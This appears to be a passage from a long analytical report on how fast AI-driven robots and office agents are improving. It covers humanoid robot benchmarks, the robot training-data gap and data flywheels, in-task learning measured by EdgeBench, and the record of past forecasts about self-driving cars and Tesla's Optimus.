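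In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, and the rest of its score came from partly finished work. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. But none of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack. They lifted boxes successfully only by pressing them between the palms without closing the fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish after the researchers had warned them that it was fragile. The dishwasher result is a better guide than the average score to whether these models could do a kitchen worker's job.

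Even when an AI model succeeds with real robot arms, it is still slow and expensive. The testing company Robocurve asked GPT-6 Astra to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average processing cost of $164. Robocurve then gave the same model better control software, which let it send several commands without waiting for a new answer each time. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, for $12.72 each, or 92% less. At that rate, processing would still cost about $190 an hour, for a job that a person does in seconds.

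### Does this ability double every two months?

The Economist claims in its November 2026 leader that, by one measure, the ability of language models in the physical world doubles every two months when they are connected to robots. The Spanish version of the leader, Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), doesn't name the measure. None of the published robot tests described above gives that figure, so The Economist's claim is the only support for it here.

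The rate of improvement differs greatly between tests. In Anthropic's study, the result rose from 0.115 to 0.389 between models released about eleven months apart. That is a little under two doublings, or one about every six months. On the humanoid test, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. At that rate, the score would double in about four and a half months at most. On Robocurve's task of putting a block into a bowl, the success rate rose from 5% for Claude Fable 5 to 95% for GPT-6 Astra within about three months, which is more than four doublings.

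None of these increases can continue for long, because a score can't pass 100%. An ability that doubled every two months would grow 64-fold in a year, so the measure would have to be open-ended, like METR's time horizon for software. As with METR's measure, a higher result wouldn't show that the robot had become reliable.

Progress is also less even than a single doubling time suggests. On the humanoid test, the Astra, Fable and Sol models gained 21 to 28 points from one version to the next, whereas Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored less than a point above Gemini 4 Argon.

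### Could frontier models leap ahead?

Frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, could make these differences less important if they became good enough to skip the usual way of improving robots. Robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data, which grow slowly. In August 2026 the American think tank FAI argued in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* that, above a certain level of ability, frontier models might control robots themselves or greatly improve the way companies train robot models. If so, forecasts based on the growth of robot data would give dates that are too late.

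The same essay concedes that robotics has so far gained little from frontier progress. The blogger ameliakmichael explains why in *How frontier AI models could leapfrog*. Robot models need a language model to understand the instruction and recognise what is on the table, and small, freely available ones are already good enough for that. A better one doesn't make the arm move better, so new releases attract little attention in robotics. In 2025, Sharrock and colleagues similarly thought that the motor model limited how well a robot could unload a dishwasher, and that the planner would become more important once motor models improved.

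RT-2 shows that this was not always so, since a larger language model gave robots new abilities in 2023. The gain came from having a decent language model at all. FAI suggests there might be another such jump at a higher level.

GPT-6 Astra appeared less than three weeks after the essay, and its results are the best evidence so far that FAI is right. OpenAI didn't design it for robots, but it could control an arm directly well enough to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pass Robocurve's block test almost every time. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports that Stanford researchers connected it to a Unitree robot, which tidied a kitchen it had never seen or been trained for. The report gives no success rate or speed, so this is only a demonstration. Astra led Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, to shorten his forecast. In August he thought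 robotics' "ChatGPT moment" could be ten years away, but after Astra he said it could come within one or two years, perhaps with OpenAI's next major model, GPT-7.

Roboticists disagree about whether such a model could run a robot by itself. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might well learn both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, thought Astra was too slow and not reactive enough to take over, and pointed out that it is too big to run on board. A robot that depends on a distant data centre also needs a smaller onboard model for when the connection fails.

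Speed is the strongest of these objections. Closing a gap of 200 to 400 times would take about eight doublings, or eight years if model speed doubled every year and four if it doubled every six months. But a robot needs that speed for balance, which a separate controller can already handle. An arm on a fixed base or on wheels can wait between movements. In one test, Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with a piece of paper, while the specialised model from the start-up Generalist took seven seconds. A restaurant wouldn't accept the slower robot, but a household might if it worked overnight and the processing were cheaper than it is now.

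FAI's other route, better training, avoids the problem of speed because a frontier model can work slowly when it writes a controller or builds a simulated kitchen, and a small, fast model then moves the robot. In a modest example, CaP-X had a 7-billion-parameter language model practice writing control programs in simulation, and the model's average success rate rose from 20% to 72%. On a real arm, its programs then lifted a cube in 84% of attempts. In another example, Robocurve developed its cheaper control software with OpenAI's coding agent. There is also room to train bigger robot models. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* estimates that the largest ones typically use about 1% of the computing power that goes into frontier models in other fields.

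This looks like the more likely way for frontier models to speed up robotics in the next few years, and it may already be happening. It will probably help least with the hard part of the kitchen job, because objects are much harder to simulate than a floor.

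## Can systems in use gather the training data that is missing?

Simulated kitchens can't yet teach a robot everything it needs to know about handling greasy plates, so it has to learn some of that in real kitchens. Robot makers hope their machines will collect the data they need while they work, as parcel-sorting robots and self-driving taxis already do. But before robots can move from sorting parcels to working in kitchens, someone will probably have to collect a lot of data on purpose.

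### How the data flywheel works

Companies call the plan a data flywheel. It has five steps:

1. A company puts a robot into a job that it does well enough for a customer to pay.
2. The robot records what its cameras see, how its joints move and whether each attempt succeeds.
3. The company picks out the useful recordings, such as failures and moments when a person had to help, and trains a new version of the control model on them.
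4. It sends the new version to every robot in the fleet.
5. The robots work faster, fail less or take on a neighbouring job, so the company sells more of them and gets more recordings.

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) gives two examples of robots that collect data while they work. Waymo's taxis record their trips, and remote operators guide them when they meet something unfamiliar. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. The machines work alone, but a few times an hour they drop a parcel and a person helps. In four years, they together sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. Ambi used the data to improve the sorting and then to teach its machines to stack parcels, a very different skill.

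Twenty-two years of data on 100 million parcels works out to about seven seconds per parcel, so an hour of it shows some 500 parcels going through much the same process. The data is excellent for learning about parcels but includes nothing about crockery.

Getting started is the hardest step. A general-purpose robot needs recordings of many tasks, objects and places, and Goldberg points out that robots can't yet make such recordings at work because general-purpose robots don't exist. For example, a kitchen robot that breaks glasses won't sell, so it can't collect the data from kitchens that it needs to stop breaking them. The thousands of robots already in factories are little help, since a welding arm repeats the same movement all day and its owner saves hardly any of the data.

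Goldberg would start with narrow jobs and expand into similar ones. To make the first robots reliable enough to sell, he would combine learned models with conventional engineering, in which programmers write out the geometry and physics. He is recommending the method of his own company, Ambi, but its record is good evidence that the method works.

Another way to start is to have remote operators do whatever the software can't. The customer then pays for finished work while the company records a person doing it. Hindustan Times notes that a robot can learn from an operator who steers it through difficult moments. The company has to pay the operators until the software improves, which could take years. A company with enough money can also buy data without serving customers.

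### How robots get their training data

Language models had an easier start because, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, people had already written vast amounts of text for their own purposes. Training a robot requires a matched record of what it saw, how it moved, what it touched and what happened next, and that record doesn't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

During teleoperation, a computer stores the camera images and the position of every motor, and a neural network later learns to predict the movements from the images. The recordings are precise and fit the robot exactly, but they accumulate slowly. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours, to teach its robot to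 turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI.

AgiBot, a manufacturer based in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in 2024 to gather training data. People there steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. *UniWAM* (2026), which presents a robot model trained largely on public datasets, lists about 891 hours of data from AgiBot's 2026 release, equal to about five weeks of continuous recording. William Shi, who heads AgiBot's European business, told Hindustan Times that every robotics company has faced a serious lack of data. According to the article, selling more robots is a better long-term solution because each one gathers more data.

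People can also record data without a robot, by wearing cameras and other sensors or by working with a pair of handheld grippers. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they work, and may offer to cover an employee's whole salary if the work is interesting enough. It also runs a cleaning company. The first three-hour visit, by a cleaner wearing sensors, is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. Hindustan Times infers that new homes are worth more to Asimov than homes it has already recorded. Its rival Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid.

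Generalist relies heavily on such human recordings. It trained the base versions of its first two models, GEN-0 and GEN-1, on data from people wearing cheap devices and used no robot data, The Robot Report says. But a robot's gripper can't do everything a hand can, so some of the movements don't carry over.

Ordinary internet video is even more plentiful, and Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. But two-dimensional video doesn't show exactly where each finger was, and he doesn't expect software to recover those positions accurately in the foreseeable future. A simulation records every position exactly, but its physics of contact is slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

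Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) compares the main sources as follows:

| Source | Similarity to the robot's own hardware | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

None of the four is best on every count, so Skild collects all of them.

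### Learning from its own mistakes

A robot trained only to copy people has few examples to learn from of how to recover from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence's paper *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a method called RECAP that adds reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The robot attempts the task alone, and a person takes over when the robot makes a mistake, which produces examples of good recoveries. The robot also gets a reward signal based on how the attempt went.

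From these results, a second network learns to estimate at each moment how well the attempt is going. A movement is labelled good if it leads to a better position than the network predicted, and bad otherwise. The control model trains on both kinds and is instructed to produce good movements when the robot is at work. Bad attempts are therefore useful training data too, which helps a flywheel because a robot at work will make many of them.

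The researchers tested RECAP on making espresso, folding varied laundry and assembling boxes. The robot got more than twice as much work done on some of the harder tasks and failed about half as often. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced another reinforcement-learning method, which speeds up work on precise tasks using only a few hours of data.

Halving the failures is a large gain, but a kitchen robot would need several such gains. The robot in the earlier example, which drops one item in a hundred, has an accident at about 45% of meals. If it dropped half as many, it would still have one at 26% of meals. To get from one drop in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the company would have to halve the rate almost seven times, and later rounds may bring smaller gains than the first. People also have to supervise the practice, though the paper suggests that a planning model could take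 over some of the work, such as putting objects back in place between attempts.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Roboticists disagree about how much data a general-purpose robot would need. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a public debate at the field's main conference in May 2025 on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Goldberg accepts that data eventually will, and his "100,000-year data gap" is an argument about how long that will take.

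To get the figure, he converted the text and images used to train a large vision-language model into the time a person would need to read or view them, a conversion he credits to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The result was about 100,000 years. (In his interview with The Robot Report, he describes the same calculation for text alone.) The largest set of teleoperated robot data at the time amounted to about one year, which companies had collected in less than a year with many robots. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He meant this as a reason to collect data differently, and he doesn't expect anyone to wait that long.

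A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. At 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens a word, someone reading without a break would get through 23,400 tokens an hour, or about 20 trillion in total. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Goldberg's estimate for text is therefore about right for the lower end of that range, but too low for the largest models.

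Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses the same reading speed but gets only 100 million hours, which he gives as 20,000 years. His figure is lower mainly because it covers less text. At that speed, 100 million hours of reading is about 2.3 trillion tokens.

The robot half of Goldberg's comparison is already out of date. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that leading systems train on 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, and 20,000 hours is more than two years. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* says that the data company Scale AI collected over 100,000 hours in 2025, and Skild has trained models on datasets of up to that size. Since 100,000 hours is about 11 years, the gap has shrunk from 100,000 to 1 to roughly 9,000 to 1. Goldberg might not count all of these hours, because he asks for video together with a robot's motor commands,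 and some of Skild's data comes from people.

A fleet could close the gap much faster than a data factory. The time it needs is

years = 877 million / (number of robots × hours a day × 365)

| Robots, each recording 10 hours a day | Time to record 877 million hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 years |
| 10,000 | 24 years |
| 60,000 (humanoids expected to ship in 2026) | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 months |

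The head of a Californian robotics company told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains video. If Goldberg's figure for YouTube is right, 10,000 robots each working 10 hours a day would take a little over eight years to record as many hours as the site's whole collection.

By this calculation, the humanoids that manufacturers expected to ship this year could nearly close the gap by 2030, but most humanoids don't have commercial jobs yet. Agility's whole fleet has reportedly worked about 65,000 hours so far, less than one ten-thousandth of what the calculation requires.

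Paying workers to wear sensors could also close the gap. At $25 an hour (an invented figure), 877 million hours would cost about $22 billion. No start-up could pay that, but a group of large companies or a government could, and they would get the recordings as fast as they could hire people.

### What is an hour of robot data worth?

In the fleet calculation, an hour of robot data counts as much as an hour of reading. There are good reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that the robot data is worth more and others that it is worth less.

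Robot data is repetitive. According to Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, a second of video of a gripper slowly approaching a cup contains much less information than 30 tokens of text. Recordings from different machines also can't simply be combined. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that robot bodies are often incompatible with one another and that data on dexterous work is often poor.

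However, a robot doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. Its control model usually starts from a language model, whose training text already covers what a plate is and why people wash it. Nobody knows how much movement data the robot needs in addition. It might need far less than the amount of text used to train a language model, but Goldberg suspects it needs more, because he thinks movement is harder to learn than language.

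Estimates of the gap differ enormously, depending on what they compare:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* | Tokens in the open robot collection OXE and in large language datasets | 200,000 times |
| Goldberg | Hours of robot data and time to read or view a model's training data | 100,000 times |
| Sawtell-Rickson | Size of the largest robot training set and time to read trillions of tokens | Over 1,000 times |
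| Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, as quoted by Wing VC | His company's data and datasets of text and images together | 10 to 100 times |

Companies could close the data gap within a few years if Levine's comparison is right, but if Goldberg's is, they need either a million robots or a better way for robots to learn. Levine's company sells models that depend on this data, though he also knows better than most people how much of it exists.

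*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, by the roboticist Chris Paxton, is a more careful version of the fleet calculation. Paxton sets the target at 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. He assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame adds only one token's worth of new information. At that rate, one robot needs about 6,300 years of continuous, useful recording. Since much of the robot's time will be wasted, he multiplies this by ten and rounds up to 70,000 years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000.

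He then divides by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people, and arrives at 0.7 years, which seems too low. Dividing by ten twice assumes that each year of robot data comes with enough other data to make 100 years in total. If it comes with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video, the total is 21 years, and the fleet would take 3.3 years to reach the target. With a target of 20 trillion tokens, closer to what a modern language model uses, it would take 33 years.

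Paxton thinks a fleet of this size would be a billion-dollar project, and says he made up many of his assumptions. The most doubtful one is that the different sources of data are interchangeable. If the hard part of robotics turns out to be the contact between the gripper and the object, ten years of human video may not replace even one year of robot data. He also warns that the robots would have to do a wide range of tasks, which he considers very hard to arrange. If a million humanoids only folded hotel towels, they would record 877 million hours in three months, but none of that data would cover other tasks, such as handling saucepans.

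### Does more data bring general skill?

Two studies from August 2026 offer some evidence that more data can also make robots better at tasks that aren't in the recordings, although the companies that sell the models ran both studies. If more data helped only with the recorded tasks, companies would have to collect data for every job separately.

Skild trained two kinds of model on datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. One kind received its task in words, as most robot models do, and the other from a video of somebody doing the task once. The two were otherwise nearly identical. Skild tested both on tasks that were not in the training data.

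| | Instructions in words | One video demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 1,000 hours of training data | 53% | 43% |
| New tasks, 100,000 hours of training data | 9% | 66% |

*Average success rate per step.*

The 9% result matters as much as the 66%, because it shows that a robot maker that collected 100,000 hours of data and trained its models in the usual way would have found them almost useless on new tasks. The benefit of a flywheel therefore depends on both how much data the model gets and how well it learns from that data.

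One demonstration worked about as well as ordinary training on 380 recorded examples. Ordinary training on 2,000 examples did better, reaching 86%. In one trial, the robot began to pot a plant by itself 11 minutes after Skild's staff started recording. It also cooked a pancake and made coffee.

The 66% success rate is for each step rather than the whole task. When the robot failed a step during the tests, a person fixed the problem so that it could attempt the next one. If the steps were independent, a robot with a 66% chance at each would complete ten in a row less than 2% of the time. Skild's robot often retries after a mistake, so the real figure may be higher, but an owner couldn't yet leave it to use a stove unsupervised.

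Generalist AI's model, GEN-1.5, learns from an even shorter demonstration. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), a person spent 3 to 12 seconds doing a task, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, and the robot then tried to copy it. It succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten tasks. After a very brief round of extra training on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations), it succeeded 83% of the time.

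Generalist had trained the model for more than eight months, and its error in predicting the next movement in unfamiliar recordings was still falling. The ability to learn from demonstrations emerged during training, although Generalist never trained the model specifically for it. This is the best sign so far that more data gives a model more general abilities, not just a longer list of tasks. In one case, Generalist taught the model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush and then gave it a dustpan, and the model scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl.

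Generalist compares this to GPT-3, the language model that first showed a broad ability to learn tasks from a few examples. The comparison is encouraging for robotics but gives little reason to expect a quick result, because language models still can't do a clerk's whole job six years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

The two companies also disagree about how much the other results prove. Skild says that rival demonstrations mostly involved tasks that were short or already in the training data. Generalist says it chose its prompts without considering what was in the training data. An independent test on objects that neither company chose would be stronger evidence than either company's claim.

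If the results hold up, it would be easier to start the cycle in which robots in use gather data that improves them. A company could sell a robot with little training for the customer's kitchen, and the staff could show it where the pans go. The first sale would then depend less on how much data the company already had. Reliability would still be a problem, because customers won't keep a robot long enough for it to improve if it fails two attempts in five.

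### Would more data help without touch?

Rodney Brooks objects to the kind of data being collected. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which hardly anyone is recording. When a kitchen worker lifts a wet glass, her fingertips feel it begin to slip and she tightens her grip before it visibly moves. A video shows only a hand lifting a glass, so in his view a robot could be trained on millions of hours of such video without learning what the worker's fingers were doing. Speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to record sounds and pictures, and he says there is no comparable tradition for touch.

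*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* supports his description of the data. According to the survey, most datasets contain only images, language and movements, and a quick fix is unlikely because the sensors themselves are also a problem.

The main evidence against him is that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at tasks with peanut butter and keys using cameras alone. Remote operation also counts against his view. As Patel notes, a person can learn within hours to do useful work through a robot, even though she feels nothing through the controls of most current equipment. Cameras and simple grippers must therefore be enough for much physical work. But the operator has handled objects all her life and can often guess what she would be feeling, which a robot trained on video can't do.

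Brooks is probably right about tasks that depend on what a camera can't capture, such as finding a fork in soapy water, and wrong about others, such as wiping a table. If touch is essential for a large part of kitchen work, robots without touch sensors won't gather the missing data, however long they work. Companies would have to fit new hands and start collecting again, and the recordings they are buying now would lose much of their value.

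### Training environments for office agents

It should be easier to start gathering training data from office agents than from robots, because a developer can run thousands of copies without building anything, and everything an agent does is already in digital form. But the most useful data belongs to the customers. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, points out that private records and internal tools never appear in training data. Even when finished work is available, it leaves out the false starts and corrections people made along the way.

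AI companies therefore pay for imitations of office work, known as training environments. An environment for the invoice desk might contain a copy of an accounting program, several hundred invoices, some with errors, and a program that checks the entries. The model attempts the task hundreds or thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever it did in the successful attempts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job advertisements for people to help produce this material, including specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the suppliers earn billions of dollars a year.

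Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, regards this spending as evidence against short timelines. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He applies the same argument to robots. If a person can do useful work by controlling today's robots after a few hours of practice, then the hardware is good enough and the robots need a better learner. Brooks disagrees and thinks the hardware and the data are both wrong.

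Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had 500,000 times as many. Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel calculates from a well-known study of training that even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs only about tenfold.

His either-or argument is weaker, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years might still pay for training environments now, since it has products to sell in the meantime. Patel mentions the reply that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says that most jobs also depend on knowledge of one company. In the later essay, he grants that even wasteful training can pay for itself, because a developer can spread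 its cost over billions of uses.

Both points hold for the invoice desk. Entering invoices is much the same everywhere, so AI agents should learn it well in training environments. But a clerk also needs to know the history of the firm's dispute with a particular supplier, which no training environment contains.

In reply to Patel's 2025 essay, a reader suggested that a group of agents could learn quickly even if each one learns slowly. Tens of thousands of copies could report what they were bad at, build training environments for those skills and share the results. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still master a new job sooner. This is the strongest version of the data flywheel. It suits common office jobs but wouldn't work for a job that only a few people do, because the copies would have nowhere to practise.

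Patel expects diminishing returns from such a process, since the first thousand agents in a profession will learn much more than the next thousand. He also notes that AI companies have claimed flywheels before, such as from chatbot use, and none gave any company a lasting lead. That is a reason not to expect a sudden jump, though the data may still have helped every company.

### How fast do agents learn during a task?

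*EdgeBench* measures something close to what Patel says is missing. It contains 134 long tasks in science, programming, office work and other fields, which took human experts an average of 57 hours. The agent works for at least 12 hours. It can test its work as it goes, and it can submit a version to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. The researchers track how the agent's best score rises over time. On average it follows the curve

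S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢₐ/t)ᵝ)

where t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the highest score the agent approaches, tₘᵢₐ is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β sets how steep the rise is. Progress is fast at first and then slows down. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

To compare models, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which all the models started with about the same score, and defined learning speed as the average gain in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The researchers' trend line for the best models doubles roughly every three months. As with the robot tests, the scores have a ceiling, so the trend can't continue for long on these tasks.

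An agent that keeps trying might also improve by luck. The researchers tested this on 17 tasks by giving Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour attempts with no memory of each other. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1, so the agent did use its experience. But the gain was modest, since starting again every two hours achieved most of the same score.

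This result and the robots that learn from one demonstration both weaken Patel's claim that such learning is missing. In both cases a model with a lot of prior training became better at learning new things, which suggests that teaching skills in advance and learning on the job may not be alternatives. But the agents in *EdgeBench* learned within a single task, by keeping notes, files and a record of earlier attempts. The tests don't show whether an agent would still benefit from those lessons in a different task a month later, as a clerk would. They also leave out tasks done mainly by operating programs through the screen, which is how a clerk does much of her work.

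The learning also relied on frequent, accurate feedback. In one run, an agent trying to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves submitted 224 versions to the judge, and only 27 of them noticeably raised its best score. Some office tasks don't allow so many attempts, such as emailing a supplier to get a missing invoice.

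## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Nearly all forecasts that machines would soon take over whole jobs were too early, some by a few years and some by decades. Forecasts of test scores, sales and investment have been more mixed, and several well-known ones were too cautious.

### Human-level machines by 1985

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. As of 2026, that forecast is 41 years overdue. Simon was an academic with no product to sell. He and his colleague Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and he expected similar methods to work elsewhere. In 1958 the two had also forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years later than they had forecast.

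In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whichever decade the prediction came from. This suggests that many people chose a comfortably distant date rather than calculating one.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, a finding that people still cite against forecasts by AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that their published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a spreadsheet error. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that comparison.

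### Self-driving cars

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said in a TED talk that his elder son would be old enough to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was determined to make the test unnecessary. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would put a car without a steering wheel or pedals into a ride-hailing service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

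All three were wrong. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford's partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 after Ford withdrew its support. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving that executives had made by 2017. By the end of 2025, the deadlines for 18 of them had passed, and none had come true.

Driverless taxis arrived later, and with more human help, than the executives had promised. Waymo, which grew out of Urmson's project, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. According to Air Street Press' *State of AI outtakes 2*, this took fifteen years and more than $10 billion. The companies don't publish how often the cars need help from remote operators, though Brooks writes that people believe it is every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

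A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service relied on these people. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a person first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the junctions. An office with one supervisor for fifty invoice agents could have the same problem if a supplier changed its invoice format and all the agents requested help at the same time.

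Robots may need less reliability than self-driving cars, but it may be harder to achieve. A self-driving car can kill someone, so it must be extremely reliable before anyone may use it, whereas a dishwashing robot that gets stuck can usually just stop. Brooks points out, though, that a car has only three main controls (steering, engine and brakes), while a humanoid with jointed hands has around 80 joints to coordinate.

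Some companies kept making optimistic promises after their first ones had failed. In October 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, to 60 cars by Brooks's calculation, all with a Tesla employee on board. According to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), Musk first announced years ago that owners would be able to send out their own cars as robotaxis, and Tesla now expects to let the first owners do so in the second quarter of 2027.

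### Tesla's Optimus

When Musk announced a humanoid robot in August 2021, he expected a prototype the following year, and one walked on stage in September 2022. His production forecasts were much less accurate. In spring 2022 he hoped to start production in 2023, but Tesla started in October 2026, about three years late. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) quotes Tesla's letter to shareholders, which describes the output of its Fremont line as the first production-quality robots the company has made.

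In March 2025 Musk told Tesla staff that the company aimed to build 5,000 humanoid robots that year and about 50,000 the next. Tesla has never published a count, but The Information reported that summer that it had built only hundreds. Tesla will almost certainly miss its 2026 target too. To make all 50,000 in the ten weeks after production started, it would have to build 5,000 a week. Musk said in October that reaching 20,000 a week would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", and that growth would be slow and bumpy at first (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*, 2026).

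The date for selling the robot has slipped as well. In April 2024, Musk thought Tesla might sell Optimus to other companies by the end of 2025, 20 months later. In October, he said he expected the first deliveries to them around the end of 2027, 14 months later. The expected wait had shortened by only six months over those 30 months. At that rate, Tesla would need almost six more years, though this is probably too pessimistic because it now has a production line.

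Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to the hands, durability and AI, and adds that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the part in shortest supply limits output. Most of the design is becoming stable, but Tesla still finds the hands the most difficult component. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", so many of the first robots will gather training data for Tesla before they do any work.

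Musk also warned in October against expecting large-scale sales in 2027. At the annual meeting on 3 December he was slightly more hopeful, saying Tesla would be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives the same date. Both statements could be true, since Tesla could build many robots in late 2027 and keep most of them.

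Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further than Musk. Asked in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to match human ability, he answered "this year". With a few weeks left, nothing suggests that he will be right. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* reports that one leading manufacturer admits its robots are at best half as productive as human workers, and only at simple tasks such as stacking boxes. Weave Robotics is taking orders for an $8,000 laundry-folding robot that can't handle sheets, blankets or inside-out clothes.

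### Agents in the workforce

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote only that this "may" happen, his forecast could hardly have failed. It proved partly right for programmers. By September 2025 customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents did not reach that point in accounts clerks' work, because a year and a half after the forecast the best ones still met only about half of their objectives in simulated office work.

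Dario Amodei made a riskier forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. His company, Anthropic, reports that in May 2026, fourteen months later, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software. If the exact share was still below 90%, his 90% forecast was at least eight months too early even for Anthropic, and most software firms were presumably further behind.

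Amodei was wrong about the date but roughly right about the size of the change. The share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecast made then that it would reach 20% by mid-2026 would have sounded sensible but been much further from the truth than his. The share is also weak evidence about jobs. People at Anthropic still decide what to build and check the results, so a company could reach 90% without having an agent that can do a programmer's whole job.

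In 2024, Musk forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, calls this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

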